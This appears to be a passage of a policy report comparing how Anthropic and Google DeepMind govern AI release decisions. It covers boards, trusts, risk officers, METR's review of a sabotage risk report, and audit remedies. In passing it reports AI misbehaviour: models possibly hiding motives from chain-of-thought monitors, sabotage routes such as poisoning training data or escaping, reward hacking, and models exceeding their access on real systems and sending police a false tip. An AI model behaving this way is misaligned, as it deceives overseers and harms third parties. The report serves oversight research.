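Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic says it created the trust because this legal form leaves directors accountable only to shareholders for how they weigh the two. In Guston's terms, the company was trying to give its board a second principal.

The trust holds a special class of stock whose only important use is to elect directors. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors, and it was to elect a majority as time passed and the company raised money, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It also received the right to advance notice of certain major board actions. By October 2026 it could fill four of seven seats.

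Anthropic then sold shares to the public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. Public investors received little control. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). That is enough to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

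凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, lists four trustees in late October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, a global health specialist
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Richard Fontaine, a national security expert
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The fifth seat was vacant. None of the four trustees is an AI researcher by profession, so they depend on others to judge technical claims. Tino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and later stepped down to work for Anthropic. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar did anything improper.

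The trust also lacked a full majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted on October 7 that one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the company's rules at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust could gain a majority by filling the seat. For one of the four seats, however, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice and put the matter to a vote of employees.

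Even with all four directors in place, the trust would have difficulty stopping a particular release. The trustees would have to persuade a majority of directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace directors who refused, and the model could be on sale before they finished. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, states that the trust can stop company decisions. That is true at least of decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk. The agreement that governs the trust is not public and may contain other powers or limits.

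The trust's strongest influence probably works more slowly, through the directors it appoints. They know the trustees can remove them, so they may ask harder questions about safety. Investors will push in the opposite direction. *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a *New York Times* article published in *The Irish Times*, predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it loses billions of dollars.

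### Testing the process on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic rehearsed its review process in 2025, before the current policy existed. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

Their argument began with three general claims. Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of work alone. It could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing something complicated. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The team did not think these claims were sufficient, so it also examined nine specific routes to disaster, including the model poisoning its successors' training data, escaping and operating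 independently, and distorting decisions inside a government.

Two groups checked the work. The first was Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose members Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic researcher recalls that the team had all the same information, checked the facts and reanalysed many of the results. The team disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

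The second was METR, the nonprofit that would later examine the Hugging Face incident. It began its review on August 20, 2025, and finished about ten weeks later. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about whether the model had crossed a more serious threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm.

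The review was most useful in testing one of those assumptions, which concerned the model's chain of thought, or written reasoning. Researchers look for dangerous motives there, but if training penalizes suspicious thoughts, a model may learn to leave them out of its writing while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

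METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it still had three significant objections to the final version.

| What Anthropic argued | What METR objected |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 could hardly conceal a dangerous motive without reasoning about it in writing | The model might act on such a motive by something like instinct, especially if training had discouraged it from writing the thought down |
| Tests of the model's behaviour were still informative, even if it sometimes recognized a test | It might recognize tests without any written reasoning, so Anthropic was too confident that this had not distorted the results |
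| Sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would require complex actions | Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the complexity, which would depend on its own precautions |

An earlier draft of METR's review contained six significant objections. Anthropic addressed many of them, which is a better sign than either quick agreement or a stalemate. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they largely agreed with the two reviews and thought more time would have settled some of the remaining disagreements.

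METR did not think its objections changed the conclusion, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had not behaved that way. This is a reason for concern about later models, because the more a safety argument relies on a model's limited abilities, the less it will apply a year later.

METR had to take some of the evidence on trust. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although those estimates mattered to its judgment of the model's abilities. To catch misrepresentations, it asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was not substantially different. METR could not publish the answers. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text for confidential information, and asked for no changes.

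Anthropic (2025) described its report on Claude Opus 4 as not "load-bearing", because the model had not reached the threshold that would have required one. The model had been on sale since May 2025, so its launch did not depend on the report. Reviewers and authors work together more easily when neither can cost the company money. Anthropic published a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, after the launch. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed a revised version from March 3. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first company-wide Risk Report, published in February, and released its findings in May 2026.

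Under Anthropic's current rules, the board and the trust can still consider a report before an outside review of it is finished. When there is an outside review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and have 30 days to comment. The company says it will work towards finishing these reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

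### Decisions on release, pauses and internet access

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than it had used before. These protections made the model harder to steal and restricted its use for developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold and called the step precautionary. OpenAI later did much the same when it treated Astra as Critical before it was sure.

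The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a bigger commercial sacrifice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. The Responsible Scaling Policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in important settings, and automated research, but not hacking. The officer must approve release decisions, but the restriction was a judgment by Anthropic's leaders, who could have decided otherwise without breaking a rule about hacking.

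Other delays that spring had little to do with formal thresholds. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February after noticing reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic credits its security team with starting the security effort, so at least some of the pressure to slow down came from technical staff.

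On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report covering the period to July 15, in which it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also disclosed that for eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. It revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that only its own staff would use.

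According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic nevertheless concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Four days later OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. On August 31 Anthropic disclosed that it had also stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with some hacking evaluations. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, and Anthropic found the first three cases only because OpenAI's July disclosure prompted it to look.

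On October 9, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that in one July case a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

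The policy clearly assigns one of these decisions, approval of the August report, to the chief executive and the officer. It is less clear who decides whether to cut off an evaluation's internet access, because running a test is not quite development or release. OpenAI found the same gap when its on-call staff let a hacking test continue in June.

### A founder in the officer's chair

The most obvious objection is that the Responsible Scaling Officer is too close to the company. In October 2024 the post passed from Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan, both co-founders and senior executives. A co-founder has a large personal stake in the company's success, and so does the chief executive who shares the decision. The policy does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

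A founder in the role is harder to ignore or dismiss, though, than a mid-level safety manager, who could lose the argument, the budget and eventually the job after opposing a launch. Anthropic has also limited the officer's control over complaints. Staff can report a suspected violation anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the officer, including an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. These rules help more when an employee suspects misconduct than when an officer sincerely underestimates a risk, which seems the more likely failure.

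A second objection is that Anthropic can rewrite the policy when it becomes inconvenient. It has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a living document, that pausing alone could make the world less safe, and that it records every change in public. The board must also approve changes after consulting the trust, but the trust cannot veto them.

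The reply about one company pausing alone is serious and may be right. But it does not explain why a company would make a firm promise and discover the problem only when keeping the promise might start to require sacrifices. Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

More troublingly, Anthropic has repeatedly redefined the threshold for automated AI research, which triggers some of its own obligations. In February 2026 the company admitted that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold then in force, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It replaced that threshold in the February rewrite, then revised the new one in April and again in July. In the July version, the threshold is not met if AI progress overall is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic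 reasonably explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. But a "highly capable" model is one that crosses this threshold, and both promises to delay depend on that label. So does the automatic requirement for an outside review when the public version of a Risk Report leaves out important information, although the trust can request a review without the label.

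Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* draws a similar lesson from the August document. He expects Anthropic and other leading developers to change a threshold, or work around it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act cautiously if a model stays below a threshold but is obviously dangerous. He thinks their recent decisions have mostly been good, and he praises Anthropic for disclosing mistakes it could have hidden. He still worries, because the whole idea was to agree in advance on what would happen.

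Anthropic has a decent record of following its own rules, judging by the evidence it has published. In 2024 it reported a few shortfalls, such as finishing a round of evaluations three days late and omitting some basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and judged that they posed minimal risk. It responded to the late evaluations partly by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, so that staff would not have to rush.

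### The six questions at Anthropic

The policy describes the officer as a designated member of staff but does not specify who can appoint or remove them. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, so the chief executive cannot remove a difficult trustee by declining to renew their term. This gives them more independence than the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have, but nobody outside the trust is clearly responsible for replacing a trustee who does the job badly.

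The officer sees the specialists' draft and their colleagues' criticism. The trust sees both only after the decision and gets its briefings from the company. It could request an outside review to get a separate opinion, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. The trustees may have had good reasons, but it is hard to think of a stronger case for outside review than a report that covered an unreleased model, a higher misalignment rating and the missing filters.

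On paper, the officer has more power over decisions than any adviser at OpenAI, because the policy requires the officer's approval as well as the chief executive's. Whether that amounts to a veto depends on what happens when they disagree. Neither has to explain publicly why they rejected a colleague's criticism, but they must pass it on to the directors and trustees, so an evaluator's objection can reach people outside management even if the chief executive dismisses it. Helen Toner and her fellow directors at OpenAI had no similar requirement to rely on when they heard about the GPT-4 features.

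About once a year, Anthropic must hire a third party to assess whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewer could look for bypassed procedures by comparing the company's decisions with the reports that were supposed to support them. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the results.

The policy gives neither the officer nor the trust dedicated staff. The officer can at least ensure that the company funds enough safety work, and the Alignment Stress-Testing team has shown that it can criticize a report in detail. The trustees need that kind of help more than the officer does. Their own adviser could have told them in August which of the report's 186 pages to question.

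## Google DeepMind's launch review and safety councils

Google DeepMind, the AI lab that builds the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, a listed company whose directors answer to shareholders. Google has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit. Four bodies review the lab's work or advise on its risks. Google has published a few lines about each, which are enough to tell them apart but don't show who could stop a release that the lab's leaders wanted.

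### Four bodies and their powers

| Body | Published members | Remit | Published decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | None | Reviews models before launch | Approves releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles | Advises teams |
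| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Recommends safety measures |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, unnamed | Long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Makes recommendations to management and Alphabet's board |

The forum has the clearest power. It "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), so it can presumably refuse one too. Google does not explain there who sits on the forum, how members settle disagreements or whether an executive can overrule them. If most members lead Gemini research and products, the forum is closer to a final check by the people who built the model than to an independent review. Products that use a model go through separate reviews, much as Microsoft tested GPT-4 again inside Bing.

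Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as a "longstanding internal review group". The council pairs an operations chief with the head of responsibility work, which fits Guston's requirement that people from both sides take part. Legg's AGI Safety Council works closely with it. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a post that Legg co-wrote, describes the AGI Safety Council as analysing AGI risk and recommending safety measures.

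No published document gives either council the right to stop a release. They can still influence one, because a project leader would be rash to ignore the chief operating officer. But this influence depends on who holds the job, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has used it.

Google's AGI Futures Council includes Alphabet directors, but it only gives advice, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a launch. The council's topics range from technical safety to "scientific moonshots" and international standards. Its published remit does not cover disputes over individual launches, such as a Gemini release.

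### A model's path to approval

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Version 3.1 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026) is dated April 17, 2026. Its main capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. For example, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Unlike OpenAI, Google does not quantify "severe".

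A model that reaches one of the misuse levels would go through these steps:

1. Staff assess a new frontier model before Google first releases it outside the company. They reassess a later version only if it has gained abilities that could undermine the original reasons for accepting its risks.
2. They run "early warning evaluations", which test for particular threats. They give the model tools and extra computing power, to find out what people could build with it. Google also sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level, so that staff have time to prepare before a model reaches the level itself.
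3. If the model passes an alert threshold, staff judge how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts where needed, and draw up a response plan.
4. If it has reached the critical level, they add safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk. They must support that estimate with a safety case.
5. "The appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may release the model only after it agrees.
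6. Staff monitor the model after release and send any material change in the safety case back for review.

Google does not specify who judges whether a model has reached a critical level, a job OpenAI gives to its Safety Advisory Group. The judgment matters because a model below every threshold counts as acceptable without a safety case.

Staff also have wide discretion over the response plan. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may consist of changing the alert threshold. Allowing this makes sense because a test can turn out to be much easier than the crime it imitates. But anyone who changes the threshold after an alert should need approval from someone who isn't waiting to launch the model, and version 3.1 doesn't require this.

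Google lets staff skip the full assessment for small releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk, so the decision does not rest with the product team. Microsoft's Bing test in India might not have qualified for this exception, because its users were members of the public.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, calls them an improvement, and they do bring some models under review earlier. A model reaches the level for stealth when, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google promises to assess the risks of such a model periodically, including risky uses by its own staff. It requires safety cases only at the critical levels, so a model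 at this level does not need one.

Most of these controls apply to release. Google can keep developing a model that has reached a critical level for misuse if it judges the model's security adequate, and it may count security as adequate if it matches other developers' security for similar models. OpenAI's rule for halting development at its own Critical level is stricter on paper.

### How Google changed the wording on who decides

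Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) records the rule from version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which named three councils. Version 3.0 (2025), published seven months later, does not name any councils.

| Version | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | Bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council | Whether to approve a response plan |
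| 3.0, September 2025 | "The appropriate governance function" | Whether the safety case is adequate |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "The appropriate governance function" | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

The old rule already let Google choose the council, through the words "such as" and "and/or". It also seems inconsistent with the post by Dragan and colleagues two months later, which lets the AGI Safety Council only make recommendations. Perhaps the council approved response plans and gave advice on everything else. Still, a journalist could ask Legg or Ibrahim under version 2.0 whether their council had approved a particular plan, whereas nobody outside Google knows whom to ask under the later versions.

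The Launch Review forum is the most likely candidate for the "governance function", because Google says the forum approves model releases. Google does not make that connection in version 3.1, which it published two months after the progress report that describes the forum. In the new one-paragraph section on governance, Google says it has "clearly defined" responsibilities at every level, with legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate problems, but it does not name any of the bodies involved.

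A general phrase lets Google reorganize without rewriting its framework, though OpenAI and Anthropic can also change the people involved, because they name a group or an officer without listing individuals. The Future of Life Institute complained in its summer 2026 index that the frameworks of five developers, including Google DeepMind, sometimes lack "clear decision authority", and Version 3.1 is a good example.

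Version 3.0 described the governance function's task as something close to a technical review, while under version 3.1 an unnamed body makes an openly political judgment about acceptable risk. The newer wording probably describes such a body's work more accurately, but it also makes the omission of the body's name more important.

Google also changed which internal uses of an advanced AI-research model need approval, from "large scale" to "high-risk" ones. The new term can cover a small team using a model to build security software, which the old one might have excluded. But it is harder to apply, because counting users is easier than agreeing on what is risky.

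### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, first to paying subscribers and developers, then within days to users of its free app. It did not publish a model card, Google's version of a system card. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

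Google published a short model card in mid-April. Experts told TechCrunch that it was thin and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. In an August open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking transparency promises it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

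Google's defence has some merit, since it published the first card before the model became generally available in June. But a label does little to limit risk when anyone with a free account can use the model. The missing information also mattered, because Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level.

The critics could make their case by comparing the day people could first use the model with the day Google published the card. They could not check whether the Launch Review forum had approved the release, what evidence it had seen or whether anyone had objected. A late card could mean that Google rushed its safety review, or that it reviewed the model carefully and was slow to write up the results.

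Two things have improved since then. Version 3.1 defines an external deployment as a release to anyone outside Google, so calling a public release experimental would not exempt it from assessment. When Google launched Gemini 3, it also published a report on how it had tested the model against the framework's thresholds and why it judged the model safe to deploy. The framework still sets no deadline for such reports. Google only aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety.

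### Moving the responsibility staff to global affairs

In August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced co-founder Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Employees saw the reshuffle as drawing the lab closer to the rest of Google, according to Nolan (2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

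According to an internal email obtained by the *Wall Street Journal* later that month, Google was also moving the lab's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs organization, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described the move as part of a wider reorganization in early September.

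The framework depends on the team's work. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), a summary of the *Journal* article. Google said the move would bring its responsibility teams closer together and help them shape safety across its models and products. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of the Gemini teams' work. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in the lab, but Google refused.

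Google had argued for the opposite arrangement two years earlier. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Responsible AI teams would move from Google's research division into the lab "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He moved other responsibility staff to a central Trust and Safety team in the same period. Both reasons make sense, because reviewers learn from the people who build a model and from reviewers elsewhere in the company. But Google gave up some closeness to model builders to get more contact with other reviewers.

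The team could be more independent if it were outside the lab. Inside the lab, the leaders who decide evaluators' pay and promotion need Gemini to launch on time. Evaluators in another division could report a bad result without endangering their own manager's project.

The staff who objected were presumably worried about their new managers, since people who lobby governments have reasons to dislike certain findings. Evidence that Gemini could help someone make a nerve agent, for example, would be unwelcome while Google is arguing against a new safety law. But a policy division can also be more cautious than a research lab, particularly if its lawyers worry about regulators. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that in early 2024 the small team that checked projects against Google's AI Principles worked in a compliance office inside global affairs. The transferred evaluators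 might do better under compliance lawyers than under lobbyists. Both the lab and global affairs answer to Pichai, so the team has the same ultimate boss as before.

The loss of technical access is the more serious practical concern. An evaluator needs to know which versions of a model exist, what tools Google plans to attach and how its training has changed. METR's questions about training, for example, led Anthropic to revise its report on Claude Opus 4. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned summary, reports that the team will keep its access to the lab's computing resources and that staff who work on model behaviour, privacy and security will stay in the lab. If so, the team can still run its tests and some safety specialists will remain close to the developers, but the team will also need a way to find out about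 recent changes to Gemini.

The team may also lose credibility outside Google. Even if the same people ran the same biological tests just as carefully, a sceptical regulator would notice that the results came from the division that lobbies regulators. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* raises this question of independence and the risk that the team will become worse at detecting threats.

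The lab did not strictly separate safety from policy either. Stanford's *Tom Lue* profile describes him as a Google DeepMind vice president who oversees its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. A team in global affairs could keep good access if the lab's leaders had to share each new version of a model with it and its evaluators had a seat on the Launch Review forum.

The transfer may also affect the Responsibility and Safety Council, which Helen King co-chairs as the lab's vice president for responsibility. If she moves with the staff, one of the council's two chairs will work for global affairs. If she stays, she may have to get much of her evidence from a team that no longer reports to the lab.

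## Failure modes across the cases and the remedies proposed

The science panels mostly advise in public, while several of the company boards can approve or stop a release but disclose little about how they do it.

| Body | Who appoints its members? | Who supplies the evidence? | What can it do by rule? | Must anyone explain an override? | Own staff? | What is public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
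| Clean air committee (CASAC) | EPA administrator | EPA staff, sometimes with specialist panels | Advise | Yes, in public | EPA provides them | Members, meetings and letters |
| FDA drug committees | FDA | The drug's maker and FDA staff | Vote and advise | Officials record reasons for their decision | FDA provides them | Members, briefing documents and votes |
| IPCC working groups | Governments elect the Bureau, which picks authors | Published research | Agree the summary with governments | Delegates may record objections | Yes | Chapters, drafts, comments and replies |
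| Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | Not published | Staff of the two companies | Reportedly approve releases | Not published | Not published | An outline of the process |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Company evaluators, with outside opinions on request | Recommend and ask for tests | No | None under the framework | Its role, but not its members or advice |
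| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Company leaders and safety staff | Require safeguards, delay or stop a release | No known public duty | None known | Members, main powers and a little testimony |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Company specialists and their internal critics | Approve, jointly with the chief executive | Not in public, but internal criticism goes to directors and trustees | None dedicated | Risk Reports, with some passages removed |
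| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees choose successors | The company, after most decisions | Elect most directors; consent to some Risk Reports | Not published | None dedicated | Members, but not the trust agreement |
| Google's Launch Review forum | Not published | Not published | Approve releases | Not published | Not published | That it exists and approves releases |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Not published | Not published | Advise | Not published | Not published | Their leaders and general remit |

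Many of the gaps in the company rows are gaps in what developers publish. In late 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On governance, Anthropic scored 49 percent, OpenAI 35, Microsoft 25 and Google DeepMind 12. The median was 20 percent, but a company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each point would score 75. The scores involve judgment and measure written promises rather than conduct, and several companies have since changed their frameworks. Still, the difference between 20 and 75 percent suggests that developers could fill many of the gaps by adopting one another's commitments.

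### Bypass

A bypass is most likely when the person who decides whether a release needs review also wants the release to happen. Microsoft's Bing test in India fits this pattern, and GPT-4 Turbo came close. The FDA did something similar when it approved aducanumab on grounds it had never put to its advisory committee.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an outside ethics board for its policing technology. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned in June 2022, after Axon announced, without first consulting them, that it planned to develop Taser-equipped drones for schools (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). The resignations made it public that Axon had bypassed the board, but they also effectively ended the board after three years. The council that Axon set up later that year gives feedback on only a limited number of products. Members can resign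 only once, and the company then chooses their replacements.

Internal audit is a less drastic remedy. An internal audit team checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board of directors instead of to management. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors examine release gates, the points at which a launch needs someone's approval, and the rules for escalating problems and overriding objections. It lists a launch without the required safety sign-off as a reason for an unscheduled review, which can produce limited findings in six to eight weeks. That is too slow to stop the launch, but an executive has less reason to skip the sign-off knowing that auditors will compare every release and public trial with the board's records.

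A technical gate would work sooner. If the software that puts a model on sale required an approval from the board's secretary, nobody could skip a review by calling the release an experiment. But a gate works only at the company that runs the release, so one at OpenAI would not have stopped Microsoft's test in India.

The board also needs to be able to call its own meetings. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board cannot respond properly to an emergency if only the company can call meetings at short notice.

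### Override without reasons

An EPA administrator who departs from the clean air committee's advice has to explain why in public. None of the AI developers has accepted a similar duty, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a chief executive agreed with a safety board or overruled it. Stelling and colleagues found that the developers' safety frameworks often leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

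Schuett and colleagues suggest making an outside ethics board's decisions binding by contract and limiting the company's right to override them. To override a decision, the directors might need a majority as large as the ethics board's. If four-fifths of the ethics board voted to delay a model, four-fifths of the directors would have to vote to release it.

Even a binding contract has limits, because the company could break it and pay the penalty. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one ethics board whose decisions were binding, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta far less than shelving a new model would cost an AI developer, so the example is only weak evidence that a developer would accept the same arrangement. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to resist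 it.

Publishing the board's recommendation next to the chief executive's decision would be easier to accept. The chief executive would keep the final say but would have to defend the decision to employees, customers and regulators.

Outside evaluators need similar protection, since a company can override their findings by editing them. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. OpenAI has since made a narrower promise to Apollo Research.

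### Control of appointments

A chief executive who picks agreeable advisers will rarely need to override them. EPA administrators of both parties have dismissed members of the clean air committee, and OpenAI's chief executive can decline to reappoint a member of its Safety Advisory Group after a year.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that in many cases a special committee should choose a board's first members and the board should choose their successors. They would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a serious reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for a decision the member made. They also warn against a company funding its board directly, because the company could threaten to withhold the money.

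Meta's Oversight Board follows much of this advice. A formation committee chose the initial members, and a committee of the board selects later ones. Members serve three-year terms, which can be renewed twice. Meta pays several years' funding in advance into a trust, which supports a budget of about $20 million a year. But Meta appoints the trustees, so it keeps some indirect influence.

A board's first appointments matter most. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on AI and shut it down a week later, after employees and others objected to some of its members. A careful selection committee might have anticipated these objections.

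When a board chooses its own successors, members may pick people who think as they do, and nobody outside can correct them. Anthropic's trust has this weakness. The Health Effects Institute avoided it by requiring both the regulator and the carmakers to accept its directors. An AI developer could similarly let someone outside management, such as a nonprofit parent or a regulator, reject nominees.

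### Information lost on the way up

Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information about the executives' own performance, as OpenAI's directors did when they were misinformed about the GPT-4 features. Warnings can also stall at lower levels of the organization, as the warning about the agents' message board did in 2026.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applies a standard scheme from banking to this problem. It divides responsibility for risk among three groups:

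1. The people who build and sell products manage the risks of their own work.
2. Risk and compliance specialists help them, monitor them and challenge their decisions.
3. Internal auditors check the work of both and report directly to the board of directors.

The first two groups belong to management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would be in the second, since it reviews other people's work but answers to the chief executive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is harder to classify because Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is meant to make decisions or challenge them. The difference matters because someone who approves a launch is poorly suited to check whether that approval was sound.

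In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), the risk officer tells directors how serious the risks are, and the chief auditor tells them how far they can trust that account. Auditors could look for dangers that evaluators never tested for, challenge an overly optimistic reading of a result, or sit in on meetings to see whether staff follow the safety framework or treat it as a formality.

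Evidence for the three-line scheme is thin, considering how widely companies use it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who knew the scheme said their organization followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is somewhat more evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. But the sample was small, and the survey measured only perceived risk.

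The scheme can also hide the problem it is supposed to solve, because specialists in the second group may not realize that they see only what the product teams choose to show them. Auditors with access to the original test results and logs could find what is missing, but Schuett sees a constant danger that senior managers will capture them too. He recommends adding outside auditors.

Internal audit could give staff another way to raise concerns. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. The engineer could go to an auditor, who could take the matter to the directors without making sensitive information public. Staff could also tell an auditor about things that involve no misconduct, such as seeing that message board.

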